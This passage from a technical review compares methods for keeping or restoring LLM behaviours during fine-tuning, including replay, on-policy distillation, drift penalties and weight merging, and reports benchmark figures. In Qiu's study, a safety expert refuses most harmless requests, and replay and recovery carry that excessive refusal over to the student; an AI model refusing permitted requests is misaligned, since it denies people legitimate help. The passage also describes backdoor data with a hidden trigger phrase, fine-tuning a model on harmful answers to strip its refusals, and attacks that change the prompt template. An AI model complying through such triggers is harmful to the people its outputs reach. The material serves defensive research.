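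The account of this stage in GLM-5's training says that it quickly recovers earlier skills, but gives no scores from before and after. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* points out that GLM-5's developers did not compare their sequence of stages with a pipeline that trains on everything jointly. Zhang lists such reports separately from the core research, as evidence that developers use the method. That seems the right weight to give GLM-5. Its use of the stage shows that a serious team considered it worth running on a very large model, but is weak evidence of how much behavior it restored.

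*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements from a 30-billion-weight NVIDIA model that also learns one area after another, and describes how the training stages interfere with each other. Training on checkable instructions can lower the ratings of ordinary chat answers. Some reinforcement learning narrows the model's choice of tokens and shortens its reasoning, which can make it worse at mathematics. Training toward human preferences can weaken instruction following.

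A distillation stage in the middle of this sequence used three teachers from the same model family. The mathematics teacher was the checkpoint saved after SFT, an earlier version of the student. The teacher for instruction following, tool use and science came from the reinforcement learning stages just before the distillation. The chat teacher was a separate branch, trained from the SFT checkpoint toward human preferences.

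The mathematics result directly compares scores before and after repair by an earlier checkpoint. The student started at 89.9% on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition. After at most 30 updates on mathematics prompts alone, it reached 92.0%, which Yang and colleagues describe as the teacher's level. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 91.0% after 25 updates. The 2.1-point gain from distillation is equivalent to less than one problem, although each score averages 64 attempts per problem.

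Chat improved far more. On ArenaHard, a test of answers to open-ended requests, scores rose from 71.5 to 85.5 on hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.0 on creative writing after 52 updates. Preference-based reinforcement learning reached 80.7 and 71.2 after 160 updates. But the chat teacher had gone through preference training that the student had not yet received, so these gains combine restored behavior with new skill.

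Instruction following itself held up well. The model scored 83.13% on IFBench, another test of checkable instructions, after the instruction stage, and the finished model scored 82.9%. Between the two tests, the model went through five other reinforcement learning stages as well as the distillation, so the scores don't isolate the distillation's contribution.

Yang and colleagues avoided some damage rather than relying on repair. They considered including answers without a visible reasoning phase in the preference training, which would have sped up learning and slightly raised some scores. They left those answers out because they damaged instruction following so much that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains.

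*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's larger model, which was distilled from more than ten specialists in two rounds. For areas without a specialist, the student's own checkpoint from before the distillation served as teacher. The report gives a "recovery" percentage for each benchmark, meaning the share of the gap between student and specialist that distillation closed, rather than the share of a lost ability that it restored. On IFBench, for example, the student rose from 78.4% to 81.7% and its specialist scored 83.0%, so the "recovery" was 71.7%. The student had scored 62.3% before its reinforcement learning, so distillation added to an earlier gain rather than repairing a loss.

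The report mentions one real repair. Before the distillation, the developers gave the student a light round of SFT on data from the teachers' training, to bring the models' reasoning styles closer together. This slightly weakened unrelated skills. The report states that distillation recovered them, but gives no figures.

Its other results help explain where repair should work. Distillation closed about 80% of the gap to the specialist on a test of whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The developers suggest that the method works best when the student can already produce the right kind of answer and only has to do so more often. Hard academic questions may require reasoning that the student rarely produces. A chat model that has started to ignore length limits or formats usually still follows some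 of them, so it is closer to the case where the method works best.

NVIDIA kept the idea in its next generation of models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that 90% of the Super model's distillation comes from four specialists and 10% from a "self-anchor", apparently a frozen copy of the student. It also reports that benchmark scores improve at different speeds, and that some peak within a few updates and then decline. A company that stops a repair when the model's IFEval score is highest may therefore miss the best point for another behavior.

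Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a model for English and eight Indian languages in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. In an experiment that did not go into the released version, they used reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores from a judge model, but some of its other abilities got worse. Distillation then restored 81% of what the model had lost, and the model kept most of its gains in judge scores.

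### Learning from weaker checkpoints

In most of these cases, the teacher is clearly better than the student at the skill to be restored. *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier checkpoint can be useful even if it scores lower overall than the student on the same task. Its models are agents that search an encyclopedia, run code or carry out steps in a simulated household. Developers usually keep only the best-scoring checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run.

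The Baidu-led team trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool and saved 100 checkpoints during training. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Some of this difference is probably luck, because every question got 100 attempts, and three successes are weak evidence of a stable skill. Still, the gap appeared in all five kinds of task the team examined.

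The method starts the student from the best checkpoint and treats every saved checkpoint as a possible teacher. At regular intervals, the software picks the checkpoint that solves the most questions the student currently gets wrong, with extra weight for questions that have stayed unsolved. The student and teacher then each attempt a batch of training problems several times. The student learns only from its own failed attempts at problems the teacher solves more often. On those attempts, the update lowers the reverse KL over the student's most likely tokens.

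| Task | Student | Best checkpoint | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with search | Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Questions with search | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.8 | 46.2 |
| Questions with search | Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics with Python | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| Simulated science tasks | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Simulated online shopping | Qwen2.5-3B | 71.8 | 75.0 |
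| Simulated household tasks | Qwen2.5-3B | 88.5 | 91.0 |

Some scores fell, though the averages don't show it. In the household simulation, the success rate for heating objects fell from 96% to 92%. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the three-billion-weight model's score fell from 35.8% to 34.3%.

Bian and colleagues also tracked individual questions in the Qwen3-4B run. Of 2,000 validation questions, the student recovered 60 it had been getting wrong and lost 45 it had been getting right, a net gain of 15 questions, or 0.75 percentage points. Some earlier checkpoint had solved every one of the 60, which fits the idea that the student was recovering old abilities. But the team chose this version of the student because it scored best on the same questions, so even this small net gain may be overstated.

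The most useful teacher was the checkpoint from update 250, which could solve 78 of the questions that the improved student still missed, even though its overall accuracy was only 52.75%. The checkpoint from update 490 had the highest accuracy of all the teachers, 54.9%, but could solve only 57 of those questions.

Distilling from a weaker teacher is safe only if the training discards most of the teacher's grades. On two sets of search questions, the full method raised the smallest model's scores from 42.1% to 45.4% and from 34.8% to 37.9%. Without the filters for problems and attempts, the scores reached only 42.7% and 35.3%. Similarly, in an experiment by Li and colleagues, unfiltered distillation toward an ancestor erased a model's gains in mathematics. A company faces the same danger if its new training has improved some answers to general requests and worsened others, because the earlier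 checkpoint is the better guide for only some of those requests.

The filters increase the compute needed for the repair. If one in ten of the student's attempts passes them, the two models together must write about 20 answers for each one used in an update. The software also has to test every saved checkpoint on the validation questions and retest the student as it changes.

The filters also need an automatic way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Search questions have reference answers, and a household simulator can check whether the tomato is on the table. To filter for tone or for judgment about when to refuse, the insurer would have to build its own grader, and using the earlier checkpoint was supposed to avoid that work.

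## The case for preventing the loss during the new training

If a company waits too long to repair a lost behavior, too little of it may remain for on-policy distillation to strengthen. Protecting the behavior during the new training avoids that risk. If the behavior never disappears, the company also needs no recovery stage, no archive of old checkpoints and no test for when to stop the repair. An insurer teaching an assistant its manuals, for example, could release the assistant as soon as it has learned them.

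There are three main ways to preserve old behaviors during the new training. Data replay mixes old training examples with the new ones, as Thinking Machines did when it added chat data to its company documents. Prompt replay keeps only the old requests. Between pages of the claims manuals, the insurer's model would answer a request such as "write a letter in lowercase", and a copy from before the training would grade each token. This is the same loop as in a recovery stage, but it runs during the new training. A drift penalty needs no old material. The model learns the manuals, but the training loss rises as its outputs on them move away from those of the earlier copy.

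Drift penalties and data replay are older than chat models. In *Learning without Forgetting* (2017), Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem recorded an image classifier's outputs on a new set of images before training it on them. They then trained it to predict the new labels while still reproducing the recorded outputs, using none of the old images. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, combined a drift penalty with data replay. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing updates on pre-training text into the reinforcement learning reduced these losses and worked better than strengthening the drift penalty. But OpenAI, unlike the insurer, had access to its model's pre-training text.

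### Five skills in sequence

Yiqiao Qiu's *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* has the most direct comparison of prompt replay with a recovery stage. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. Qiu used on-policy distillation to train it on five public experts, which other teams had trained from the same model, in the order logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. Each skill got 20 or 21 updates, with 32 prompts per update and four answers per prompt. Qiu then tested the student on 14 benchmarks, two or three for each skill.

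On a replay update, the student answered a prompt from an earlier skill, and a frozen copy of the student from the end of the previous stage was the teacher. Qiu kept no earlier experts or older checkpoints for these updates. In the recovery runs, the student went through all five stages without protection against forgetting, then received 35 more updates with its own five stage-end checkpoints as teachers. GLM-5's last stage and one of the methods tested in ACLArena, another 2026 study, work the same way as the recovery runs.

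| Training | Updates | Average of 14 tests | Safety | Instruction following | Average with balanced safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 0 | 35.72 | 38.89 | 22.69 | 38.43 |
| No protection | 104 | 42.87 | 39.30 | 36.34 | 45.84 |
| Recovery stage at the end | 139 | 48.64 | 53.58 | 35.39 | 46.89 |
| Replay, shared budget | 132 | 46.66 | 48.66 | 36.29 | 48.51 |
| Replay, 3 updates per earlier skill | 138 | 48.12 | 51.75 | 35.76 | 47.64 |
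| Replay, 7 updates per earlier skill | 174 | 48.95 | 53.34 | 35.10 | 47.53 |
| All experts at once | 208 | 49.02 | 55.32 | 34.70 | 47.60 |

Without protection, the final safety score was almost the same as the starting score. Recovery and the larger replay share both brought it above 53, compared with 62.66 for the safety expert. The safety stage also did the most damage to other skills. The unprotected student's average on the nine tests of logic, mathematics and code fell from 49.10 to 39.52 during that stage, while students with even a small amount of replay stayed above 48.

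Some of the measured forgetting was a change of answer format. MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, requires the answer on a line that begins with "ANSWER:". After the mathematics stage, the unprotected student usually put its answer in a box instead, and its score fell from 46.74 to 35.58. Over the first three stages, the student lost 7.41 points under the official scoring but gained 1.95 when Qiu also accepted boxed answers. It reasoned about as well as before but had stopped putting its answer where instructed.

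### How large a difference has to be

Replay with seven updates per earlier skill scored 0.31 points higher than recovery, too small a difference to show that replay works better. Retesting the same checkpoint with different random seeds gives averages with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The table reports the mean of three such tests for each trained configuration, so a difference between two of them must be about 0.46 points to exceed this noise.

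Repeating the training adds variation. Qiu trained four of the configurations twice, and the two runs of a configuration differed by up to 0.75 points. Over both runs, replay gained 5.77 points over unprotected training and recovery gained 5.90, so the two methods tied. If the same estimate of training noise applies to configurations trained only once, two of them would have to differ by about 1.5 points before the difference could be distinguished from noise.

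Under the shared budget, every stage had seven replay updates, regardless of how many earlier skills had to share them. In total, logic got 16 updates, mathematics seven, code four and safety one. The student trained this way was 1.17 points ahead of recovery after three stages but 1.97 points behind after five. Giving every earlier skill three updates in each stage raised the average by 1.45 points and took six more replay updates, 34 instead of 28. A single run can barely establish a gain of this size, but a plausible explanation is that the shared budget gave the later skills too few updates.

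To make each replay update more effective, Qiu also matched the student's internal activity to the teacher's, in addition to its token probabilities. This added about one point under the shared budget but had no measurable benefit when each skill had its own share, and it more than doubled the time per replay update. A recovery stage after replay also helped mainly under the shared budget, where it raised the student's score by 2.47 points, compared with 0.28 for a student with seven updates per skill.

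### Safety scores and refusals of harmless requests

The safety score averages three tests. Two measure how often the model replies safely to harmful requests, and the third measures how often it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Recovery and the larger replay share raised the rate of safe replies on StrongREJECT, one of the harmful sets, above 90%. But the students trained this way answered only 16% to 27% of the harmless requests, while the original student had answered 89% and students with shared-budget replay answered 71% to 83%.

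The cause is the safety expert, which answered only 25% of the harmless requests. Replay and recovery preserved its behavior, including the excessive refusals. When Qiu gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the shared budget moved ahead of recovery, the larger replay shares and training with all experts at once. An insurer that wants an assistant to discuss arson claims might therefore prefer the shared-budget student. On the 11 tests that don't measure safety, though, replay with seven updates still scored higher than the shared budget, 47.76 to 46.12.

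Qiu also made four models by combining weights without training, and their scores are another reason to be cautious about averages. A plain average of the five experts' weights scored 45.07, below every student trained with replay. TIES, a merging method that keeps only the largest 20% of each expert's weight changes and resolves conflicts between their directions, scored 52.29 with all five experts merged at once, above every trained student. It scored 50.42 when the experts were added one at a time, and 47.74 when applied to the checkpoints from the unprotected run.

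The model made by merging one expert at a time gave safe replies to only 19.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 91.1% for replay with seven updates. It also refused far fewer harmless requests, so its balanced average was still high, at 53.24. Conditions here were favorable for merging, because all five experts came from the same student and their weights had moved by at most 0.5% of the size of the student's.

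In Qiu's experiment, the student learned every new skill from an expert by on-policy distillation, while the insurer has only manuals. Training on fixed text usually causes more forgetting, so the insurer might need more replay than Qiu did. Qiu also tested only one small model and taught the skills in only one order.

Qiu cites two results from other settings that favor acting during training. In one language-model experiment with stored data and correct labels, distillation interleaved with training scored higher than a distillation phase afterwards. In a robotics experiment, CIDER, which interleaves learning and distillation, kept a 100% success rate over six stages, while consolidating separately trained experts at the end reached 51.3%.

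### What replay and recovery cost

With $b$ replay updates per earlier skill in every stage, a sequence of $K$ stages needs

$$b\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

replay updates, because stage two has one earlier skill to protect, stage three has two, and so on. At seven updates per skill, that makes 70 over five stages and 315 over ten. A single recovery stage at the end needs seven updates for each of the $K$ skills, or 35 and 70. Replay therefore becomes much more expensive in a long sequence. In the tenth stage, the student would spend 63 updates on old skills and only 21 on the new one.

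This comparison assumes that nobody needs the model before the last stage. A company that trains its model on new manuals and releases it every year would have to repair it before each release. The last row of the table covers this case, with a recovery stage of the same seven updates per skill after every training stage from the second on.

| Additional updates | 3 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages | 15 stages |
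|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in every stage | 21 | 70 | 315 | 735 |
| One recovery stage at the end | 21 | 35 | 70 | 105 |
| Recovery after every stage | 35 | 98 | 378 | 833 |

For yearly releases, then, the large saving from recovery disappears.

Recovery also requires the checkpoint from the end of every stage, while replay needs only the previous model and the new expert. Most companies can easily store these checkpoints, since an eight-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and ten of them fit on an ordinary disk. The requirement matters more when a team has already deleted its old checkpoints, or when each one is so large that loading ten teachers in turn is a burden.

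Recovery does, however, have better teachers. Its teacher for mathematics is the checkpoint saved right after the mathematics stage, whereas replay's is the latest model, which may already have lost some mathematical ability. Such losses could build up over many stages, but they made no visible difference over Qiu's five, where replay and recovery tied.

Training five stages without protection took 3.4 hours on four A100 processors. Adding recovery raised this to 4.5 hours, and adding replay with seven updates per skill raised it to 5.8. When the recovery stage was doubled to 70 updates, training took 5.6 hours and the score didn't improve. Both methods also slightly weakened the newest skill, instruction following. Recovery lowered its score by 0.95 points compared with no protection, and replay with seven updates per skill lowered it by 1.19 points compared with the shared budget.

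### Learning from a better-informed copy

Replay adds old material to the training. Another approach changes how the model learns the new material so that its behavior drifts less.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, called SDFT. Two methods share that abbreviation, and this is the on-policy one. It needs a set of questions with good example answers. The student sees a question and writes its own answer. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model that also sees the example answer, along with a request to respond in its own way. Training then moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. For the insurer, the teacher would grade the student's answer about water damage using the correct answer, which the student would not see.

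The method works only if seeing an example lets the teacher answer correctly without greatly changing how it writes. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-calling test. The model solved 42% of the tasks without an example and all of them with one. The teacher, which was given the example, was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model trained on the examples with SFT was 1.26 nats away.

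To test how well the model learned new knowledge, the team used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it had never seen. After further training on the raw articles, it answered only 9% of the questions fully correctly. SFT on questions and answers reached 80%, and the new method reached 89%. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80% and the new method scored 98%. The teacher needed both the article and the answer, since the score fell to 75% when it was given only the article.

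To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues averaged six tests of general ability, including IFEval. When they trained on three new skills separately, only their method improved the new skill without a significant drop in this average. SFT caused substantial forgetting, and following it with the repair that Thinking Machines proposed recovered only part of the loss. When one model learned the three skills in sequence, their method preserved the earlier skills, while with SFT the model lost each skill as it moved on to the next.

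This is the most direct evidence that prevention can work better than repair, but it has gaps. The team chose each method's settings for the best score on the new skill, so nobody tuned SFT or the repair to forget less. IFEval, which measures instruction following, is one of six tests in the average, so a 12-point drop on it would lower the average by only two points. None of the six tests measures refusal of harmful requests.

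The method can also preserve a style of answering that the new examples lack. The team trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out its reasoning, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened its responses from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With the informed teacher, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. Shi and colleagues saw similar shortening when they trained their chat models on brief factual answers.

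The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long to train, because the student has to write answers. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with SFT, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did four and seven points better, respectively. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which made sense only for the teacher. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly removed them.

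### Does a better-informed teacher prevent forgetting?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dispute that this kind of training is safe by default in *Denser ≠ Better*. They tested SDPO, a closely related method in which the teacher sees a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. Both methods train on the student's own answers, so that can't explain any difference in forgetting between them.

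A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO, scoring 56.42% on mathematics after the first stage compared with GRPO's 44.67%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had dropped to 34.38%, close to the original model's 32.71%, and its tool-use score was 9.93%, below the original model's 48.90%. When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at every update, the model collapsed in the third stage and never recovered. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

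Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Let $P_0$ be the original model's distribution over complete answers to a prompt, and $P_B$ the distribution that results from following the informed teacher. Of all distributions that are correct as often as $P_B$, let $Q$ be the one closest to $P_0$. It changes only the overall odds of a correct answer and has no new preference among the correct ones. Then

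$$\mathrm{KL}(P_B \,\|\, P_0) = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_B \,\|\, Q)$$

The last term is drift that the improvement didn't require. It can come from the teacher assigning higher probability to the layout or line of reasoning of the solution it has seen. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't depend on either. However, the equation doesn't prove that GRPO ends up at $Q$, and the claim that extra drift causes extra forgetting is an assumption.

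The experiment counts less against Shenfeld and colleagues than it first appears to, because SDPO ran at ten times the learning rate of GRPO, and higher learning rates cause more forgetting on their own. SDPO also differs from SDFT in how it measures the gap between teacher and student and in what information it gives the teacher. The experiment does show that training on the student's own answers doesn't guarantee retention.

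Both teams found that results depend on how quickly the teacher is updated to match the student. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher limited learning and that using the current student as the teacher made training unstable. In Wang's mathematics runs, training with a teacher that followed the student quickly gave an average of 65.34% on five tests, while training with a frozen teacher gave 71.88%. Replacing the teacher with the current student every ten updates, and freezing it in between, gave 72.94%.

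### Adding the original model to ordinary fine-tuning

A company may prefer to keep SFT and add protection against losing behaviors. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. First, the original model rewrites each example answer in its own style. If the rewrite stays close in meaning, another model merges it with the example answer, and several judges pick the best of a few attempts. Second, the student trains on the merged answers with SFT. It also writes its own answers to the same questions, and the original model, which sees the merged answer, grades them token by token. RAFT keeps adjusting the weight of the loss from this grading so that the two training losses count about equally.

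The RAFT experiments used three small chat models and five domains, with about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs per domain. The table shows averages over the domains, in percent.

| Model | IFEval, original | IFEval, SFT | IFEval, RAFT | Domain questions, original | Domain questions, SFT | Domain questions, RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 31.2 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 10.6 | 12.8 | 17.2 |
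| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 7.3 | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 55.5 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 21.6 |

The paper's main gains over SFT, 10.2% on IFEval and 23.2% on domain questions, are relative and amount to about 2.9 and 3.4 percentage points. Most of the IFEval gain comes from SmolLM3-3B, and the other two models had lost little to begin with. SmolLM3-3B started at 31.2% on IFEval, but Shi and colleagues measured 71% for it before their own training, so the two teams must have run the test quite differently. On MS-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, RAFT kept an average of 89.2% of the original models' scores, compared with 76.8% for SFT. Some of the domain tests appear to have only about 60 questions, so a single answer can move a score by more than 1.5 percentage points.

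One of the comparison methods, which prunes the weight changes that seem most likely to cause forgetting, kept IFEval scores exactly at their original level on all three models. But Llama-3.2-3B's domain accuracy was no higher after this training than before. Li and colleagues report both scores because a model can retain its old behavior by learning nothing new. Retention and learning also conflict when the grading loss has a fixed weight. With SmolLM3-3B on cultural texts, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lifted MS-Bench from 57.5% to 64.5% but lowered domain accuracy from 16.7% to 15.0%. The adjustable weight reached 65.0% on MS-Bench and 19.7% domain accuracy.

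### A penalty that tightens when the data looks dangerous

Goel and colleagues adjust a drift penalty for a different purpose, to protect refusals. Their loss for each batch of training data is

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

Here $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures drift from the original model, and $s$ estimates risk on a scale from 0 to 1. $\beta$ rises when a batch looks harmful, which keeps the model close to its old outputs, while the model can learn more freely from batches that look harmless.

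The estimate can come from a judge model that reads the answers, or from a simple classifier that reads the original model's internal activity before that model starts writing. The classifier scores above 0.9 at separating harmful from harmless prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software can also compute the original model's probabilities once and store them, so that model doesn't have to run during training.

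The team trained five models for 20 passes on 300 harmful examples from HEx-PHI. Ordinary SFT raised the attack success rate to about 97% on all five. With the adjustable penalty, the final rate was between 1.7% and 9.1%. A fixed constraint did about as well on the two Llama models (4.3% and 6.7%, against 3.7% and 6.7% with the adjustable penalty) but clearly worse on the two Qwen models (about 14%, against 5.7% and 9.1%).

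The adjustable penalty had a larger advantage when the training data contained a hidden trigger. Half the examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other half taught it to comply whenever a certain phrase appeared. After SFT, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% of the harmful requests that included the phrase. The fixed constraint reduced this to 21%, and the adjustable penalty reduced it to 3.7%.

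These are attacks, whereas the insurer's problem is slow damage from harmless text. Goel and colleagues report that their method also preserves safety when the text is harmless, but its design is less suited to that case. Claims manuals would get a low risk score, so the penalty would fall toward its minimum for almost all of the training. Yet Guo and colleagues undid most of a model's refusals with only 100 harmless examples. Protection against that kind of loss depends mainly on how high the company sets $\beta_{\min}$, and a high minimum again limits how much the model can learn from the manuals.

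## The case for combining weights instead of training

A drift penalty protects old behavior by restricting what the model can learn from the new text, whereas weight merging leaves the new training unrestricted and mixes the old weights back in afterwards. On this view, the company doesn't need to teach the lost behavior again, because the downloaded weights still produce it and arithmetic can add it back. Merging takes minutes on an ordinary processor and, in the simplest case, needs no prompts. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) recovered about 99% of several specialists' gains by merging in an eight-billion-weight model, with less success in smaller ones. Choosing how much of each model to use is slower, since someone has to test every candidate mixture.

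### How the arithmetic works

Interpolation between two checkpoints sets every weight to a point on the line between its old and new values:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

If a weight was 0.20 in the download and 0.30 after training on the manuals, a λ of 0.5 makes it 0.25. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) uses this method to restore refusals without extra safety data. The method suits the insurer because it requires only the two checkpoints the company already has.

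The difference in the second set of brackets is called a task vector. When several models descend from the same starting model $\theta_0$, a company can add up their task vectors, each with its own weight:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k, \qquad \tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$$

Task vectors can cancel each other. Suppose three models changed the same weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. The average change is only +0.1, which may be too small to serve any of the three. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES merging in 2023 to reduce this problem. TIES sets all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero, which leaves trimmed vectors $\hat\tau_k$. For each weight $j$ it then adds up the remaining changes, notes whether the total is positive or negative, and averages only the changes with that sign:

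$$\theta_j = \theta_{0,j} + \frac{\lambda}{|A_j|}\sum_{k\in A_j}\hat\tau_{k,j}, \qquad A_j=\Big\{k : \operatorname{sign}(\hat\tau_{k,j}) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \hat\tau_{i,j}\Big)\Big\}$$

In the example the total is positive (+0.3), so with λ at 1 TIES averages the two positive changes, +0.4 and +0.2, and changes the weight by +0.3. It ignores the −0.3, which may have mattered. The TIES merges in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* had high average scores, but the one built stage by stage gave few safe replies to harmful requests.

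Interpolation pulls every weight back toward the download, including those that hold the new claims procedures. A company that only wants its refusals back can add a safety vector instead. In principle this is the difference between a model's weights after and before safety training. In practice that training usually teaches helpfulness too, so the difference contains both. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, got around this by making a harmful copy of the aligned model. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then used the difference between the original and the copy:

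$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{new}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}})$$

They tried it on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had lost some of their refusals through ordinary training on instructions, code or mathematics. With γ at 0.5, the average share of harmful answers on three existing question sets fell from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning, and from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA. On the team's own set of 550 questions, it fell from 22.2% to 4.3% after full fine-tuning. This last result is weaker evidence because the 100 questions used for the harmful copy came from the same set.

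Later variants try to add less. *LSSF* (2026) extracts a few dominant directions from the safety vector and adds only those, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with a safe model. A safety vector also may not protect the model under a different system prompt. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that, after this kind of repair, attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time when the attacker changed the prompt template.

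### Why merging and distillation can agree

When the models are close together, averaging their weights can have almost the same goal as matching a teacher's token probabilities, even though the two methods seem to have little in common.

If the student's weights equal the teacher's, the KL between them is zero, its lowest possible value. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, so a small step in any direction raises the KL only through the curvature. For a small weight change $\Delta$ away from the teacher,

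$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the teacher's token probabilities respond to changes in its weights. The approximation is the same for reverse and forward KL.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation minimizes a sum of such terms, one for each teacher. If teacher $d$ has weights $\theta_d$, Fisher information $F_d$ and a share $p_d$ of the prompts, the weights that minimize the approximate sum are

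$$\theta^{*} = \Big(\sum_d p_d F_d\Big)^{-1} \sum_d p_d F_d\, \theta_d$$

This is a weighted average of the teachers, in which each teacher counts most for the weights its answers depend on. Matena and Raffel proposed the same formula as a merging method in 2022, from a different argument. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues proved in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) that it also minimizes the distillation loss, up to terms that are negligible when the models are close.

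A model with a single weight makes this concrete. Suppose the weight was 0 in the insurer's download and is 1 after training on the manuals. The old behavior is very sensitive to it, with a Fisher information of 9, and the new skill is less so, with a Fisher information of 1. If both teachers count fully, the loss at weight $w$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9\,w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1\,(w-1)^2$$

The loss is lowest at $w = (9 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1)/(9+1) = 0.1$, where it equals 0.45. The plain average, $w = 0.5$, gives 1.25, while returning to the old weight, $w = 0$, gives 0.5, only slightly above the minimum. The optimum keeps a tenth of this weight's change from fine-tuning, so a merge can score well on this loss while losing most of the new skill.

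The formula also helps explain how Thinking Machines could restore chat behavior without erasing what its model had learned about the company. With only one teacher, the loss is lowest at the teacher's own weights. But weights that don't affect chat answers have little or no Fisher information on chat prompts, so distillation should barely move them. Interpolation moves every weight back by the same proportion, whether or not it matters for chat.

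The approximation fails when the models are far apart. Suppose a teacher chooses between two opening words with equal probability, and a single weight is the difference between their logits. The Fisher information is 0.25. If the student's weight is 1 and the teacher's is 0, the true reverse KL is 0.111 nats and the approximation gives 0.125. If the student's weight is 5, the true value is 0.65 but the approximation gives 3.1, so a merge based on it would put too much emphasis on avoiding this loss.

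Nobody can compute the exact merge in practice either, because the full Fisher matrix for a model with three billion weights has about 10¹⁹ entries. The result also describes the best possible weights, and a distillation run of a hundred updates may end far from them.

### A merge that beat a distilled student

Liu and colleagues made the problem manageable by searching only among weighted sums of the task vectors. With three specialists, they had only three weights to choose. They also replaced the sum of the losses with the worst loss in any one area, since how much each area should count is rarely known. Their software estimates these losses from the specialists' answers to prompts that have no reference answers, and this took less than two GPU-hours.

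They tested the method on SmolLM3-3B, with public specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following that all came from one starting model. Another team had trained the distilled student, also public, for 600 updates, or 144 GPU-hours.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist on its own area | 27.24 | 26.27 | 53.52 | 35.68 |
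| Distilled student | 24.53 | 21.18 | 47.12 | 30.93 |
| Equal average of the specialists | 20.81 | 19.15 | 44.77 | 28.24 |
| Task vectors added at full strength | 24.35 | 22.81 | 46.77 | 31.31 |
| Approximate Fisher merge | 24.11 | 23.59 | 47.99 | 31.90 |
| Merge with the lowest worst-area loss | 23.86 | 24.09 | 49.60 | 32.52 |

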